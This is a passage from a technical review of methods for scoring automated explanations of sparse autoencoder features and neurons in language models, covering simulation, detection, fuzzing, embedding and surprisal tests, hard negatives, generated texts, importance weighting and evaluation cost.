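*Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives this formula for rare events in general. When p is tiny, false positives make up most of the denominator unless f is tiny too. For the explanation to reach even 50% precision on the corpus, f would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%.

A balanced test is too small to tell these two rates apart. Paulo and colleagues used 100 active and 100 inactive texts per feature in their main experiments. With 100 inactive texts, the chance of no false positives is 37% if f is 1% and 99% if f is 0.01%. A result with no false positives is therefore compatible with a corpus precision of either 1% or 50%.

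Balanced accuracy stays at 99.5% on the corpus, so it does not reveal the problem either. When a concept is rare, doubling the number of positive labels barely changes the share of inactive inputs labeled correctly. Balanced accuracy did poorly on overly broad labels in Oikarinen and colleagues' experiment for the same reason.

Low precision on the corpus can also come from the judge's errors. Even with a flawless explanation, a judge that wrongly answered yes to 1% of inactive texts would produce exactly the same numbers. Testing on ordinary text in its natural proportions would then mostly measure the judge's errors. Balanced tests avoid this problem and are useful for comparing explanations, but their precision figures do not apply to the corpus.

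Gao and colleagues argued in 2024 that the problem would get worse as autoencoders got larger. Larger autoencoders tend to have rarer, more specific features, and both changes lower precision. In the example above, the feature is active on one text in 10,000, and corpus precision is 1%. With the same false-positive rate, precision would be about 9% for a feature active on one text in 1,000 and 0.1% for a feature active on one in 100,000.

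A small autoencoder might have a single feature for the word "stop", active on 100 texts. The explanation "the word 'stop'" describes it perfectly. A larger autoencoder might instead have a more specific feature, for "stop" after "don't" or "can't", that is active on only 20 of those texts. The old explanation still has perfect recall for the new feature, but its precision falls from 1 to 0.20. A top-and-random test could easily give the explanation the same score for both features.

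Measuring precision properly would require running the simulator on many more texts, which Gao and colleagues considered extremely expensive with GPT-4. They instead used a cheaper method based on short word patterns, which can test only very simple explanations.

The bias toward recall has persisted beyond the original method. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) scored explanations on inactive texts and on texts from across each feature's range of activations, then used only the features with high scores to detect AI-written text. They still list this bias as a core limitation of their work and of the field.

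They give the example of a feature that is active on "Tom", but only after "Hello". If "Tom" always follows "Hello" in the dataset, the explanation will probably be "the word 'Tom'", and it will get a perfect score. Sampling more of the dataset would not expose the error, because n in Huang and colleagues' formula is zero. The test would need new texts, such as ones written for the purpose.

Dugan and colleagues also tried to estimate how common the problem was. They had language models turn some explanations into regular expressions (exact search patterns for text) and compared the matches with the features' activations. About half the explanations were nearly perfect, with an F1 score of at least 0.995, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees. The check was informal, and search patterns work best for explanations about particular words or punctuation, so the proportion may differ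 for more abstract features.

### Narrow explanations from the strongest activations

A test built around the strongest activations can also hide the fact that an explanation is too narrow. If the explainer was given the same kind of text, the test rarely includes whatever the explanation missed about the unit.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues at Google described an early version of this problem in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), before language models were writing the explanations. They looked for the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in the final layer of BERT, a language model that turns a sentence into a list of 768 numbers.

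In a collection of Quora questions, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they described historical events and began with dates. In a collection of novels, they were about people taking things such as a business card or a walkie-talkie out of pockets and bags. Anyone who looked at only one collection would have found a clear and convincing explanation and missed the others.

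The researchers then examined sets of ten sentences from four collections, with two people looking for patterns in each set. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most strongly activated a neuron, compared with 14% of randomly chosen sets. Neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each across the four collections.

Random combinations of neurons produced patterns just as often, in 82% of sets. A pattern among the top sentences is therefore weak evidence that the model uses a neuron to represent the concept those sentences share. Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest that patterns appear partly because BERT gives similar sentences similar numbers, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction are likely to be close to one another and have something in common. The four collections also occupy different regions of BERT's internal space, so each has different extreme sentences.

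Bolukbasi and colleagues recommended testing any interpretation on several datasets. Gao and colleagues later borrowed the word "illusion" for explanations that are too broad, but neuron 221 mainly shows the danger of explanations that are too narrow. "Questions about the meaning of songs" may fit the top Quora sentences perfectly while leaving out everything that activates the neuron in other datasets.

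The same thing can happen within a single dataset with sparse autoencoder features. Paulo and colleagues tested their explanations on ten texts from each tenth of the activation range and 100 inactive texts. Explanations based on the strongest activations were better at rejecting inactive texts than explanations based on the whole range, but their accuracy fell faster as the activations got weaker. Paulo and colleagues point out that this weakness would not have shown up if the test had used only the strongest activations.

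Simulation scoring is therefore biased toward recall of the strongest activations. Tests in which a model writes new texts that fit the explanation have the opposite bias, toward precision. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) notes that these tests can give high scores to slightly narrow explanations but penalize broad ones, because some of the new texts will not activate the feature. By contrast, tests in which a judge sorts activating texts from random ones penalize narrow explanations and tend to penalize slightly broad ones only lightly.

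## Detection, fuzzing and other classification tests

### The case for yes-or-no answers

In a July 2024 blog post, EleutherAI introduced two simpler tests, detection and fuzzing, in which the judge sorts texts instead of predicting a number for every token. Paulo and colleagues at EleutherAI then added surprisal and embedding scores, along with a test of a feature's effect on the model's output. The four text-based tests measure how well an explanation separates texts that activate the feature from texts that don't, regardless of how strongly the feature activates.

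The argument for ignoring strength is that a rarely active feature varies mainly in whether it is active at all. Suppose a feature is active on a share p of tokens, and its non-zero activations have mean m and standard deviation s. A perfect yes-or-no prediction, with m wherever the feature is active and 0 everywhere else, captures this share of the variation:

(1 − p)m² / [(1 − p)m² + s²]

The term (1 − p)m² comes from whether the feature is active, and s² comes from how strongly it is active. If p is tiny and the standard deviation is half the mean, a yes-or-no prediction captures 80% of the variation. With the same spread, it captures 67% for a unit that is active on half of all tokens, so the argument suits sparse features better than neurons. The argument is also weaker when activation strength varies more. If the standard deviation equals the mean, a yes-or-no prediction captures at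 most 50% of the variation, however rare the feature is.

Random test texts would seldom activate a rare feature. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* points out that every correct answer would then be "no", so the test could not show whether the explanation can be used to recognize the feature.

Paulo and colleagues avoid this by drawing 100 activating and 100 inactive texts separately. They take ten activating texts from each of ten equal-sized bands of activation strength, so the mix of weak and strong activations is roughly the same as in the corpus, unlike in a top-and-random test.

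Because the groups are the same size, plain accuracy and balanced accuracy are equal, and guessing gives 0.5. Random explanations had a median score of 0.51 on both detection and fuzzing. If a judge is right about 75% of the time, its score on a random sample of 200 texts has a margin of error of about ±0.06. A gap of 0.02 between two explanations of one feature therefore means little, but the same gap between averages over hundreds of features can be meaningful.

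### Detection

In detection, the judge receives an explanation and five short texts in random order, with nothing highlighted. It predicts which texts activate the feature and answers with a list such as [1, 0, 0, 0, 1]. Whether each text activates the feature is independent of the others, so the judge cannot answer by elimination.

One of the worked examples in the judge's prompt uses an explanation about positions in American football, specifically the tight end. The sample answer is 1 for a text about the tight end Rob Gronkowski, and 0 for a text about a defensive end and one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*. But it is also 1 for a text about tackles and guards, which are not tight ends, so the example does not apply the explanation strictly.

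Detection can reveal both kinds of error, since recall falls when the judge rejects an activating text and precision falls when it accepts a non-activating one. But random inactive texts are still a weak test of precision, which is why the explanation "the word 'stop'" had a balanced accuracy of 0.96 in the earlier example.

Detection also doesn't test whether an explanation identifies where in the text the feature is active. Suppose a feature is active only on the periods in legal documents. The explanation "legal documents" would sort the texts almost perfectly without mentioning periods. For this reason, Paulo and colleagues describe detection as more forgiving than simulation.

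Detection has since become part of a widely used benchmark for sparse autoencoders. *SAEBench* (2025) uses GPT-4o mini as the judge and tests each feature on 14 texts. Ten are random, two have the highest activations, and two are sampled in a way that favors stronger activations. With only 14 texts, a single answer changes a feature's accuracy by seven percentage points. The sample also favors strong activations. If the ten random texts are all inactive, a judge that always answers no is right 71% of the time. These scores are more useful as averages over many features than for judging individual explanations.

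### Fuzzing

Fuzzing also tests whether an explanation fits specific tokens within a text. The judge again sees an explanation and five texts, but some tokens in each text are enclosed in markers. For each text, it answers 1 if every marked token fits the explanation and 0 otherwise. The name comes from software testing, where engineers feed a program random or malformed inputs to find its weaknesses.

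In EleutherAI's original version, all the texts activated the feature. The researchers took seven texts from each of the ten bands, marked the active tokens in five, and marked randomly chosen inactive tokens in the other two. That gave 50 correctly marked texts and 20 wrongly marked ones. The number of tokens they marked in each wrongly marked text was the average across all texts.

This design catches an explanation like "legal documents", which doesn't help the judge distinguish a marked period from any other marked word. However, it can miss an explanation that names the right token but ignores the context. With "the word 'stop'", the judge would accept "don't <stop>" and reject "<please> don't stop". It would get every answer right because the test includes no texts that use "stop" in another context, such as a text about a bus stop.

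Paulo and colleagues found a real feature with this pattern in Google's Gemma 2 9b. Its explanation, which described verbs that link a subject to further information, often in a formal tone, scored 0.90 on fuzzing but only 0.43 on detection, which is worse than guessing. When the researchers marked "is needed" in a sentence about the software Magento, the judge correctly accepted it. Without the marks, the judge rejected sentences like this one and accepted others that did not activate the feature. Linking verbs appear in a great many English sentences, so the explanation is reasonably good for identifying the tokens that activate the feature but poor for identifying the texts that contain them.

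Fuzzing can be too easy even as a test of location. Another feature's explanation, which described web addresses containing query parameters (the part of an address that requests specific data), scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation. A simulator has to work out which parts of the address activate the feature. In fuzzing, the judge only has to distinguish a marked piece of an address from a marked word that most likely has nothing to do with one. Random marks seldom land on the wrong part of an address, where the explanation would be hardest to apply.

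When EleutherAI's researchers read through their early results, they found that fuzzing "utterly fails" on examples with the wrong tokens marked. They suspected the task was too hard for the judge, Llama 3 70b. This worried them because they had chosen the wrong tokens at random and expected them to be easy to reject.

Later results suggest that judges got better at rejecting wrong examples. Paulo and colleagues report a median fuzzing score of about 0.76. With equal numbers of right and wrong examples, a judge must reject at least 52% of the wrong ones to score 0.76, even if it accepts all the right ones. It could still make many mistakes, and accuracy alone does not show whether it is accepting wrong examples or rejecting right ones.

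The method for placing the wrong marks can also reveal which examples are wrong. Chen examined fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features. In these runs, the wrong examples are texts that do not activate the feature. The software sets the number of marks in them by counting every active token in the activating texts, but it marks only the stronger ones in the activating texts themselves. On GPT-2 features, wrong examples therefore averaged 3.6 marks and right ones 1.9. A rule given the number of marks on the wrong examples, but not the explanation, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models.

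The judges do not seem to have exploited this. When Chen gave both groups the same pattern of marks, the counting rule fell to chance, but the score of a local copy of one judge, Llama 3.1 70b, changed by only 0.001.

### Surprisal and embedding similarity

The surprisal test uses no questions or answers. It relies on the idea that a good description of a text makes the text easier to predict. The judge is a base model, meaning one that has learned to continue text but not to follow instructions. Paulo and colleagues give it a few descriptions, each followed by matching sentences, then the explanation and the text they want to test. They measure how probable the model finds the text, and repeat the measurement with the placeholder description "Various unrelated sentences". The information value of explanation z for text x is

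V(x, z) = log P(x | z) − log P(x | placeholder)

The subtraction matters because some texts are much more predictable than others. A familiar proverb, for example, has a higher probability than a string of random digits under any description. Comparing each text with itself removes most of that difference and leaves the effect of the explanation.

Suppose the log probability of one activating text rises from −64 with the placeholder to −60 with the explanation. Its information value is 4, so (using natural logarithms) the explanation makes the text about 55 times as probable. A second activating text has a value of 1, and two inactive texts have values of 1.5 and −0.5. The surprisal score is the AUROC of these values, which is the share of pairs of one activating and one inactive text in which the activating text has the higher value. This is true of three of the four pairs, so the score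 is 0.75.

The embedding test treats the explanation as a search query. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Paulo and colleagues embed the test texts and an instruction to retrieve sentences related to the explanation. They then calculate the cosine similarity between the query q and each text e:

similarity = Σqᵢeᵢ / √(Σqᵢ² × Σeᵢ²)

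The score is again an AUROC, which here measures how often activating texts are closer to the query than inactive ones. The researchers used an embedding model with 400 million parameters, and one with 7 billion gave similar scores. Because the small model is fast, they suggest the method for quick experiments and for testing more of a feature's activations.

Neither test checks which token is active. Both also seem better suited to explanations about a text's subject than to explanations about individual words. A model assigns a noticeably higher probability to a text about banking when it is preceded by "text related to banking", but saying that a text contains "of" has little effect because almost any English text does.

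An explanation can score well on simulation but poorly on embeddings. In an example from Paulo and colleagues, a feature was active on "plus" in phrases such as "plus installation and construction costs", and its explanation was about logical operators and conjunctions. The simulator predicted the activation on the right token, and the explanation scored 0.73 on simulation. Its embedding score was 0.43, because a sentence about construction costs is not similar in meaning to a description of conjunctions.

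The reverse happened with a feature whose explanation described words for direction, movement or progression. The embedding model detected motion in most of the activating sentences, and the explanation scored 0.74. The simulator predicted activation on the wrong words, including "waited" in a sentence where the feature was active on "to close down", and the simulation score was 0.04.

### How closely the tests agree

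EleutherAI first compared its tests with simulation in 2024. For each explanation, the researchers averaged the balanced accuracy on detection and fuzzing. This average had a Pearson correlation of 0.61 with the simulation score, so the two measures share about 37% of their variation. EleutherAI treated the comparison as a sanity check and did not regard simulation as the ground truth. A correlation close to 1 would have suggested that the new tests shared simulation's bias toward recall.

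Paulo and colleagues later compared all the tests on 800 explanations of features from four layers of Gemma 2 9b. The table gives the Spearman correlations:

| | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Fuzzing | | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Detection | | | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Embedding | | | | 0.79 |

Simulation agrees best with fuzzing, the only other test that involves individual tokens. Surprisal and embedding scores agree best with each other, and both use whole texts. Detection also uses whole texts, but as in fuzzing, a language model reads the explanation and answers yes or no. Detection correlates fairly well with all of the tests except simulation. An explanation's rank can therefore depend heavily on the test. The correlation between surprisal and simulation is only 0.15, so a researcher who chose explanations by surprisal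 would learn almost nothing about their simulation scores.

Some of the disagreement comes from simulator errors. On a smaller set of 100 features, Paulo and colleagues replaced Llama 3.1 70b with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the simulator and left the other tests unchanged. Simulation's correlation with fuzzing rose from 0.69 to 0.75, with detection from 0.31 to 0.38, and with surprisal from 0.02 to 0.10. These gains are modest, so most of the disagreement between simulation and the whole-text tests is probably because they measure different things.

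The correlation between detection and fuzzing scores has varied more across studies. In 2024, EleutherAI found none when the explainer had seen randomly sampled activating texts. The judge's failure on wrongly marked examples may explain this, since it would have made the fuzzing scores less informative. Later studies found a clear correlation. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, report correlations of 0.64 for 105 features of a small model, 0.71 for 50 features of Gemma 2 9b, and 0.59 for 230 features of Pythia-160m. These results show that the two tests have a lot in common but still differ enough to justify running both.

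### Tests that skip the written explanation

A low score on any of these tests has at least two possible causes. The feature may have no clear meaning, or the explainer may have described a clear feature badly. Paulo and Belrose tried to separate the two with an intruder test, which uses no explanation. The judge sees five texts, four that activate a feature and one that does not, and has to pick out the intruder. Random guessing is right 20% of the time. If the judge can find the intruder but the feature's explanation scores badly on detection or fuzzing, the low score is probably due to the explanation.

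With a language model as the judge, intruder scores correlated at 0.78 with fuzzing scores and 0.56 with detection scores. This suggests that fuzzing is the better guide to whether a feature is interpretable, though part of the difference may come from the test format, because the intruder test, like fuzzing, marks active tokens and uses random marks in the intruder text.

Paulo and Belrose also replaced the search query in the embedding test with other texts that activate the feature. A standard embedding model did this poorly, and its scores correlated at 0.46 with the language model's intruder scores. They suspected the embedding model was not processing the markers around active tokens correctly. After they fine-tuned it on similar examples, the correlation rose to 0.77.

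Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes two more tests of this type, in which the judge sees examples of a feature's activations instead of an explanation. In the contrastive test, a language model writes two sentences that are as similar as possible except that only one involves a given concept, such as photosynthesis or sarcasm. The judge then predicts which sentence activates the feature. In the sort test, the judge sees the strongest examples for two features and decides which feature a new text is more likely to activate. Random guessing is right half the time on both tests.

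The researchers built the contrastive test after noticing that a feature for flowers might be active on a description of one flower and inactive on a description of another. A judge given a random sample of unrelated texts would be unlikely to discover this.

### Which examples the explainer sees

Classification tests also lowered the cost of comparing ways to write explanations. EleutherAI showed the explainer the 10, 20 or 40 examples with the strongest activations, a sample from the strongest 200, a sample from the whole range of activations, or a mixture. Explanations based on the whole range scored higher than the narrower ones based on the strongest examples. The researchers expected this because the test texts also came from the whole range.

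Paulo and colleagues repeated the comparison with features from Gemma 2 9b and found the following median scores:

| Examples shown to the explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of activating texts | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Sample from each band of strength | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Strongest activations only | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |

The differences in fuzzing and detection scores are small compared with the variation between features, since the middle half of fuzzing scores in each row spans almost 0.2. The embedding scores differ in the opposite direction, perhaps because the more specific explanations from the strongest examples give the embedding model a clearer subject to search for.

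Other changes to the explainer's prompt had similarly small effects. Raising the number of examples from 10 to 40 increased the median fuzzing score from 0.73 to 0.76, and using 60 did not increase it further. Neither longer excerpts nor having the explainer reason step by step before answering made a significant difference.

For individual features, the choice of examples shown to the explainer can make a large difference to the scores. One feature in Gemma 2 9b was active on "buffer" and related words. Given only the strongest examples, the explainer described a buffer as something that separates or protects, in settings such as chemistry and data processing. Given examples from the whole range of activation strengths, it also included "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. The broader explanation scored 0.93 on detection and 0.95 on fuzzing, while the narrower one scored 0.74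 and 0.80.

For another feature, the strongest examples worked much better than examples from the whole range. The explanation based on the strongest examples described food and events involving food, often with leftovers, and scored 0.89 on both tests. The examples from the whole range were so varied that the explainer missed this pattern. It produced an explanation about tokens near prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity, which scored 0.54 on detection and 0.57 on fuzzing, barely better than chance.

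Neither sampling method would have suited both features. A researcher could ask the explainer for one explanation from each sample and keep the higher-scoring one, which would have given the better explanation in both cases. The final score should then come from a fresh set of texts, because choosing the higher of two noisy scores slightly overstates how good the chosen explanation is.

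## Finding texts that expose a wrong explanation

A test can catch an explanation that is too broad only if it includes texts that fit the explanation but do not activate the feature. A random sample seldom includes any, as the "2001" example showed. Paulo and colleagues conclude that random inactive texts cannot show whether a feature responds to a word everywhere or only in certain contexts. A hundred such texts can show that "the word 'stop'" is a better explanation than "French words", but they probably cannot show that the feature activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "can't".

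Random inactive texts are easy to collect and still in common use. *DECODE* (2026), which looks for the causes of failed explanations, relies on them for detection. Other researchers search the corpus for more revealing texts or have a language model write some.

### Hard negatives

A hard negative is a text that resembles the activating texts but does not activate the feature. One way to find candidates is to look for the same word in a different context. Bricken and colleagues did this for 20 of the 60 examples in their test, choosing tokens that had strongly activated the feature and showing them in other contexts. For a feature active on "the" in writing about machine learning, these examples would have "the" in writing about something else, and the explanation "the word 'the'" would wrongly predict activity on them.

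This approach is less useful when a feature responds to a subject or a style rather than to particular words. EleutherAI therefore used the sparse autoencoder to find confusable texts. As autoencoders get larger, one broad feature often splits into several narrower ones. In an autoencoder with 512 features, Bricken and colleagues found one feature for base64, a way of writing data as a string of letters and digits. With 4,096 features, they found three, each for a different kind of base64 string. "Base64 text" fits all three, so only strings from the other two kinds can show that it is too broad an explanation for any one feature.

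Features that split in this way tend to have similar decoder directions, which are the patterns the autoencoder adds together to rebuild the model's internal state. EleutherAI found each feature's nearest neighbors by the cosine similarity of these directions and used texts that activate the neighbors as counterexamples.

The choice of inactive texts can greatly change an explanation's score. Suppose a detection test of the explanation "the word 'stop'" uses 50 activating texts and 50 random inactive ones, four of which also contain "stop". A judge that accepts every text containing the word gets a balanced accuracy of 0.96. If all 50 inactive texts are instead ones that activate a neighboring feature for bus stops and train stops, the judge wrongly accepts every one, and its balanced accuracy falls to 0.50.

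However, neighboring features are often active together. A judge is right to accept a text that activates both, so such a text is not a counterexample. EleutherAI had not fully accounted for this overlap in 2024 and left its results in an appendix. According to Paulo and colleagues, early work of this kind showed that a significant fraction of explanations could not distinguish a feature from very similar ones.

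The solution is to check the feature's own activation as well as its neighbor's. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the hard negatives are texts on which a feature with a similar decoder direction is active and the feature under test is not. The researchers collect up to 50 of these per feature, along with 50 random inactive texts, and report a separate AUROC for each group. Comparing the two shows how much of a good score depends on easy negatives.

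Near misses are another source of test texts. Some autoencoders set a feature's activation to zero unless it exceeds a threshold, and a near miss is a text on which the feature's value stays below that threshold. The tests in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) use 20 activating texts, 10 texts with zero activation and 10 near misses. This method doesn't require a neighboring feature, so it helps when the autoencoder has no separate feature for the confusable texts. But near misses are defined by the feature's response, so they may look nothing like the texts the explanation describes.

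### Texts written to fit the explanation

In generation scoring, a language model writes new texts that fit the explanation, and the researchers run the subject model on them to see whether the feature is active:

generation score = texts that activate the feature / texts written

If every text really fits the explanation, this is an estimate of precision. Huang and colleagues looked for false positives in much the same way when they audited neuron explanations.

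EleutherAI applied the method to 300 explanations of features from a GPT-2 autoencoder with about 131,000 features, asking for ten texts per explanation. For a significant fraction of the explanations, the new texts did not activate the feature. EleutherAI suggested that the explanations may have left out context that the feature depends on, or that the model writing the texts may have been bad at the task.

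Ten texts also give only a rough estimate for any one explanation. If half of all texts that fit an explanation activate the feature, the number of successes out of ten will be anywhere from two to eight in about 98% of tests. The 300 results together are more informative than any one of them.

The method barely measures recall, because the model never writes the texts that the explanation leaves out. Given the explanation "'stop' after 'don't'", the model could write ten sentences containing "don't stop", and the explanation could score a perfect 1 even though it misses every text with "can't stop".

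An explanation that is too broad can also escape detection. A model asked for sentences with the word "stop" might repeatedly write "don't stop" and never mention a bus stop. The score therefore depends on what the model tends to write, which may be quite different from the corpus. EleutherAI considered asking for counterexamples directly, but noted that models are not good at writing texts that almost contain a concept.

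### Clarity, responsiveness and purity

*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses both generated texts and corpus texts because they reveal different mistakes. It has three measures of how well an explanation matches a feature's activations, and a fourth for the feature's effect on the model's output.

Clarity compares generated texts that fit the explanation with texts from the corpus. It uses the AUROC of the feature's activations, rescaled so that chance is 0 instead of 0.5:

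clarity = |2 × AUROC − 1|

For a sparse feature, clarity is nearly the same as the generation score. If a share s of the generated texts activate the feature and almost none of the corpus texts do, the active generated texts rank above the corpus texts. The inactive ones tie with the corpus texts, and each tie counts as half. The AUROC is then s + ½(1 − s), and clarity is s.

Responsiveness and purity use only corpus texts. The researchers draw 500 texts per feature, 50 from the strongest activations and the rest from across the activation range. A judge rates each text 0 if it does not fit the explanation, 1 if it partly fits and 2 if it clearly fits, and the researchers discard the texts rated 1. Responsiveness applies the clarity formula to the remaining texts, so it is high if the texts that fit have stronger activations than the texts that don't.

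Purity is the average precision, calculated by going down the list of texts from the strongest activation to the weakest:

purity = Σ (rⱼ − rⱼ₋₁) × pⱼ

At each position j, p is the share of texts up to that point that fit the explanation, and r is the share of all fitting texts that have appeared by then. Suppose five texts, in order of activation, are rated 2, 0, 2, 0 and 0. One fitting text is at the first position, where p is 1, and the other is at the third, where p is 2/3. Each raises r by ½, so purity is ½ × 1 + ½ × 2/3, or about 0.83. Responsiveness is 0.67, because the fitting text ranks higher in five of the six pairs of a fitting and a non-fitting text.

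Purity treats the feature as a detector of the concept. This swaps the names precision and recall, so purity is closer to the explanation's recall. Low purity suggests that the feature also responds to things the explanation leaves out, as a polysemantic unit does.

One of Puri and colleagues' features is active on the expression "under someone's belt", but its explanation was just "belt". Responsiveness and purity were high because the explanation was close enough to sort the sampled corpus texts well. Only the generated texts revealed the error. They were about belts and did not activate the feature strongly, so clarity was low.

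The researchers found many such cases when they tested 1,000 neurons or features at a time from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2b, using explanations they had generated themselves:

| Units explained | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Features, autoencoder with about 16,000 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Features, autoencoder with about 65,000 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

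Features in the smaller autoencoder had higher purity than neurons but lower clarity. These features tend to have a single meaning, but the explainer often describes that meaning too broadly. Clarity fell further in the larger autoencoder, more than the other two measures did. This fits Gao and colleagues' prediction that overly broad explanations would become a bigger problem as features became more specific.

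Puri and colleagues also looked at published explanations of neurons in Llama 3.1 8b. The 10% with the highest simulation scores were only marginally better than the whole sample on clarity and responsiveness, and were worse on purity.

### Feature sensitivity

When a generated text fails to activate a feature, the feature may be unreliable rather than the explanation wrong. An unreliable feature is active on some texts about a subject and inactive on others that look just the same. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, test for this without using the explanation. They show a language model 15 short texts that activate a feature and ask it for ten more like them. The feature's sensitivity is the share of these new texts that activate it.

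In early trials, adding an automated explanation to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. The researchers think this was because the explanations were sometimes too general, which is consistent with the low clarity scores in *FADE*.

One known cause of low sensitivity is absorption. An autoencoder may have one feature for mathematics and another for algebra. Because training rewards it for using few features at once, the mathematics feature may stay inactive on algebra, where the algebra feature is already active. "Mathematics" then describes everything that activates the mathematics feature, but some texts about mathematics do not activate it. No simple explanation could have high precision for such a feature, because the exceptions result from how the autoencoder divides concepts among its features.

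Tian and colleagues tested 2,061 features from a million-feature autoencoder trained on Gemma 2 2b. Of the 1,347 whose explanations scored at least 0.9 on detection, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. The researchers describe this as many interpretable features having poor sensitivity, though it is about 6% of the high scorers. The detection score is a poor predictor of which features have low sensitivity, as the correlation between the two measures was only 0.24.

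To check whether the language model had written bad imitations, people compared texts with a feature's activating examples without knowing where the texts came from. They rated 79% of the 62 generated texts that had failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of texts that had activated it. They called only one of the 62 unrelated. The results are less certain for three of the eight features that had high detection scores and a sensitivity of zero. Their sensitivity may be zero because the new texts began with the relevant words, which gave the feature no earlier context.

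Average sensitivity fell as autoencoders got larger, from 0.92 to 0.94 in those with about 65,000 features to between 0.85 and 0.87 in those with a million. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for how often the features were active, and it appeared in all seven types of autoencoder they tried.

These averages probably make the features look better than they are. The researchers excluded any feature with fewer than 15 activating examples in two million tokens, and any that often became inactive when its examples were shortened. This removed 51% of the sampled features at the smaller size and 79% at the larger, leaving mostly common features that need little context.

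### Weighting the results

Hard negatives reveal errors, but a test full of them exaggerates how often those errors occur in ordinary text. A test with too many activating texts has the opposite effect on precision. Importance weighting corrects for both. If p is the probability of drawing a text from the corpus at random and q is the probability of drawing it for the test, the text gets a weight of w = p/q. The corpus average of any quantity h can then be estimated from n test texts:

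average of h ≈ (1/n) × Σ w(xᵢ)h(xᵢ)

Take the 1,000 texts from the "stop" example again, and test the explanation "the word 'stop'" on ten texts from each group:

| Group | Share of corpus | Share of test | Weight | Judge answers yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Don't stop" or "can't stop" (active) | 2% | 33.3% | 0.06 | 10 of 10 |
| "Stop" in another setting | 8% | 33.3% | 0.24 | 10 of 10 |
| No "stop" | 90% | 33.3% | 2.70 | 0 of 10 |

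Without weights, precision is 10/20, or 0.50. With weights, the true positives add up to 10 × 0.06 = 0.6 and the false positives to 10 × 0.24 = 2.4. Weighted precision is 0.6/3.0, or 0.20, which is the correct figure for all 1,000 texts.

The estimate is unstable even with the weights. If the judge also accepted one of the ten texts without "stop", that would add 2.7 to the false positives and lower precision to about 0.11.

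Bricken and colleagues faced a severe form of this problem. They gave tokens from random texts a weight of 1. They weighted tokens from texts chosen for the feature's activations by the share of all tokens on which the feature is active, multiplied by the share of those activations that fall in the same interval of strength. If a feature is active on one token in 1,000 and the interval contains a tenth of its activations, the weight is 0.0001.

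Nearly all the weight therefore fell on random texts, where the features were almost never active. An explanation could score well by leading the judge to predict zero nearly everywhere, while even a few false positives lowered the score sharply. Many features had weighted scores close to zero. The hard negatives had little effect on the score because they got the same tiny weight as the strongest activations.

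Choosing the test texts with the weights in mind reduces this instability. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to image models, with people as judges. The aim was to estimate the correlation between a neuron's activations and whether each image contains the concept named in the explanation. Labeling all 50,000 images for one neuron and one explanation would have cost about $600, and a small random sample would often contain no examples of a rare concept.

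A correlation is the average, over all images, of the standardized activation ā times the standardized label c̄. The estimate varies least if each image's chance of selection is proportional to the size of that product. The labels are unknown before the study, so the researchers estimated them with SigLIP, an inexpensive model that rates how well a text matches an image. They then mixed in some uniform sampling:

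q = 0.8 × q(SigLIP) + 0.2 × p

Since q is at least 0.2p, no weight can exceed 5, so no single answer can dominate as it could in Anthropic's test. The method needed about one-thirteenth as many images as random sampling for the same accuracy. In an earlier version of the study, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), choosing images by activation alone also did much better than random sampling, which is useful when no cheap model can guess the labels.

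The judges' mistakes were the other difficulty. The paid raters were wrong about 23% of the time, which does the most damage when a concept is rare. The researchers therefore combined the ratings using Bayes' rule. If a concept is present in 5% of images and two of three raters say they see it, a majority vote counts it as present. But the probability that it is there is only

0.05 × 0.77² × 0.23 / (0.05 × 0.77² × 0.23 + 0.95 × 0.23² × 0.77) ≈ 0.15

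If all three ratings are yes, the probability rises to about 0.66. Using these probabilities as labels cut the number of ratings needed to about a third. SigLIP's estimate for each image can replace the flat 5% starting probability.

Together, the two techniques cut the cost of evaluating 1,000 pairs of neurons and explanations from about $90,000 to $2,160, using 180 images per neuron and three raters per image. At that budget, the researchers expected the estimated correlations to be off by about 20% on average. Using SigLIP's labels with no human raters increased the error by about 15%.

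Even the best method of generating explanations achieved an average correlation of only about 0.2. It was the only one tested that was designed to explain the whole range of activations. Newer methods based on language models did no better than simpler ones, partly because they focused on the strongest activations and produced explanations that were too specific.

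## What scoring costs and what a weaker judge loses

Hard negatives, weak activations and larger samples all make a test more informative, but the judge has to read every added text. Companies that run language models charge by the token, with one price for the tokens a model reads (input) and a higher one for the tokens it writes (output). With the token counts taken per feature, the cost of a test is

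cost = number of features × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

### Where the money goes

Paulo and colleagues counted the tokens needed to score one explanation on 100 texts. In detection, the judge receives five texts at a time, so 100 texts take 20 queries of about 850 input tokens each. About 600 of those tokens are instructions and worked examples that are identical in every query, so most of the money is spent on repeating them. The explanation and the five texts take up only about 250 tokens, and the judge's answer takes 12.

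Simulation takes far more tokens. The costs in this table are for 100,000 features at 2024 prices, with no discount for repeated instructions:

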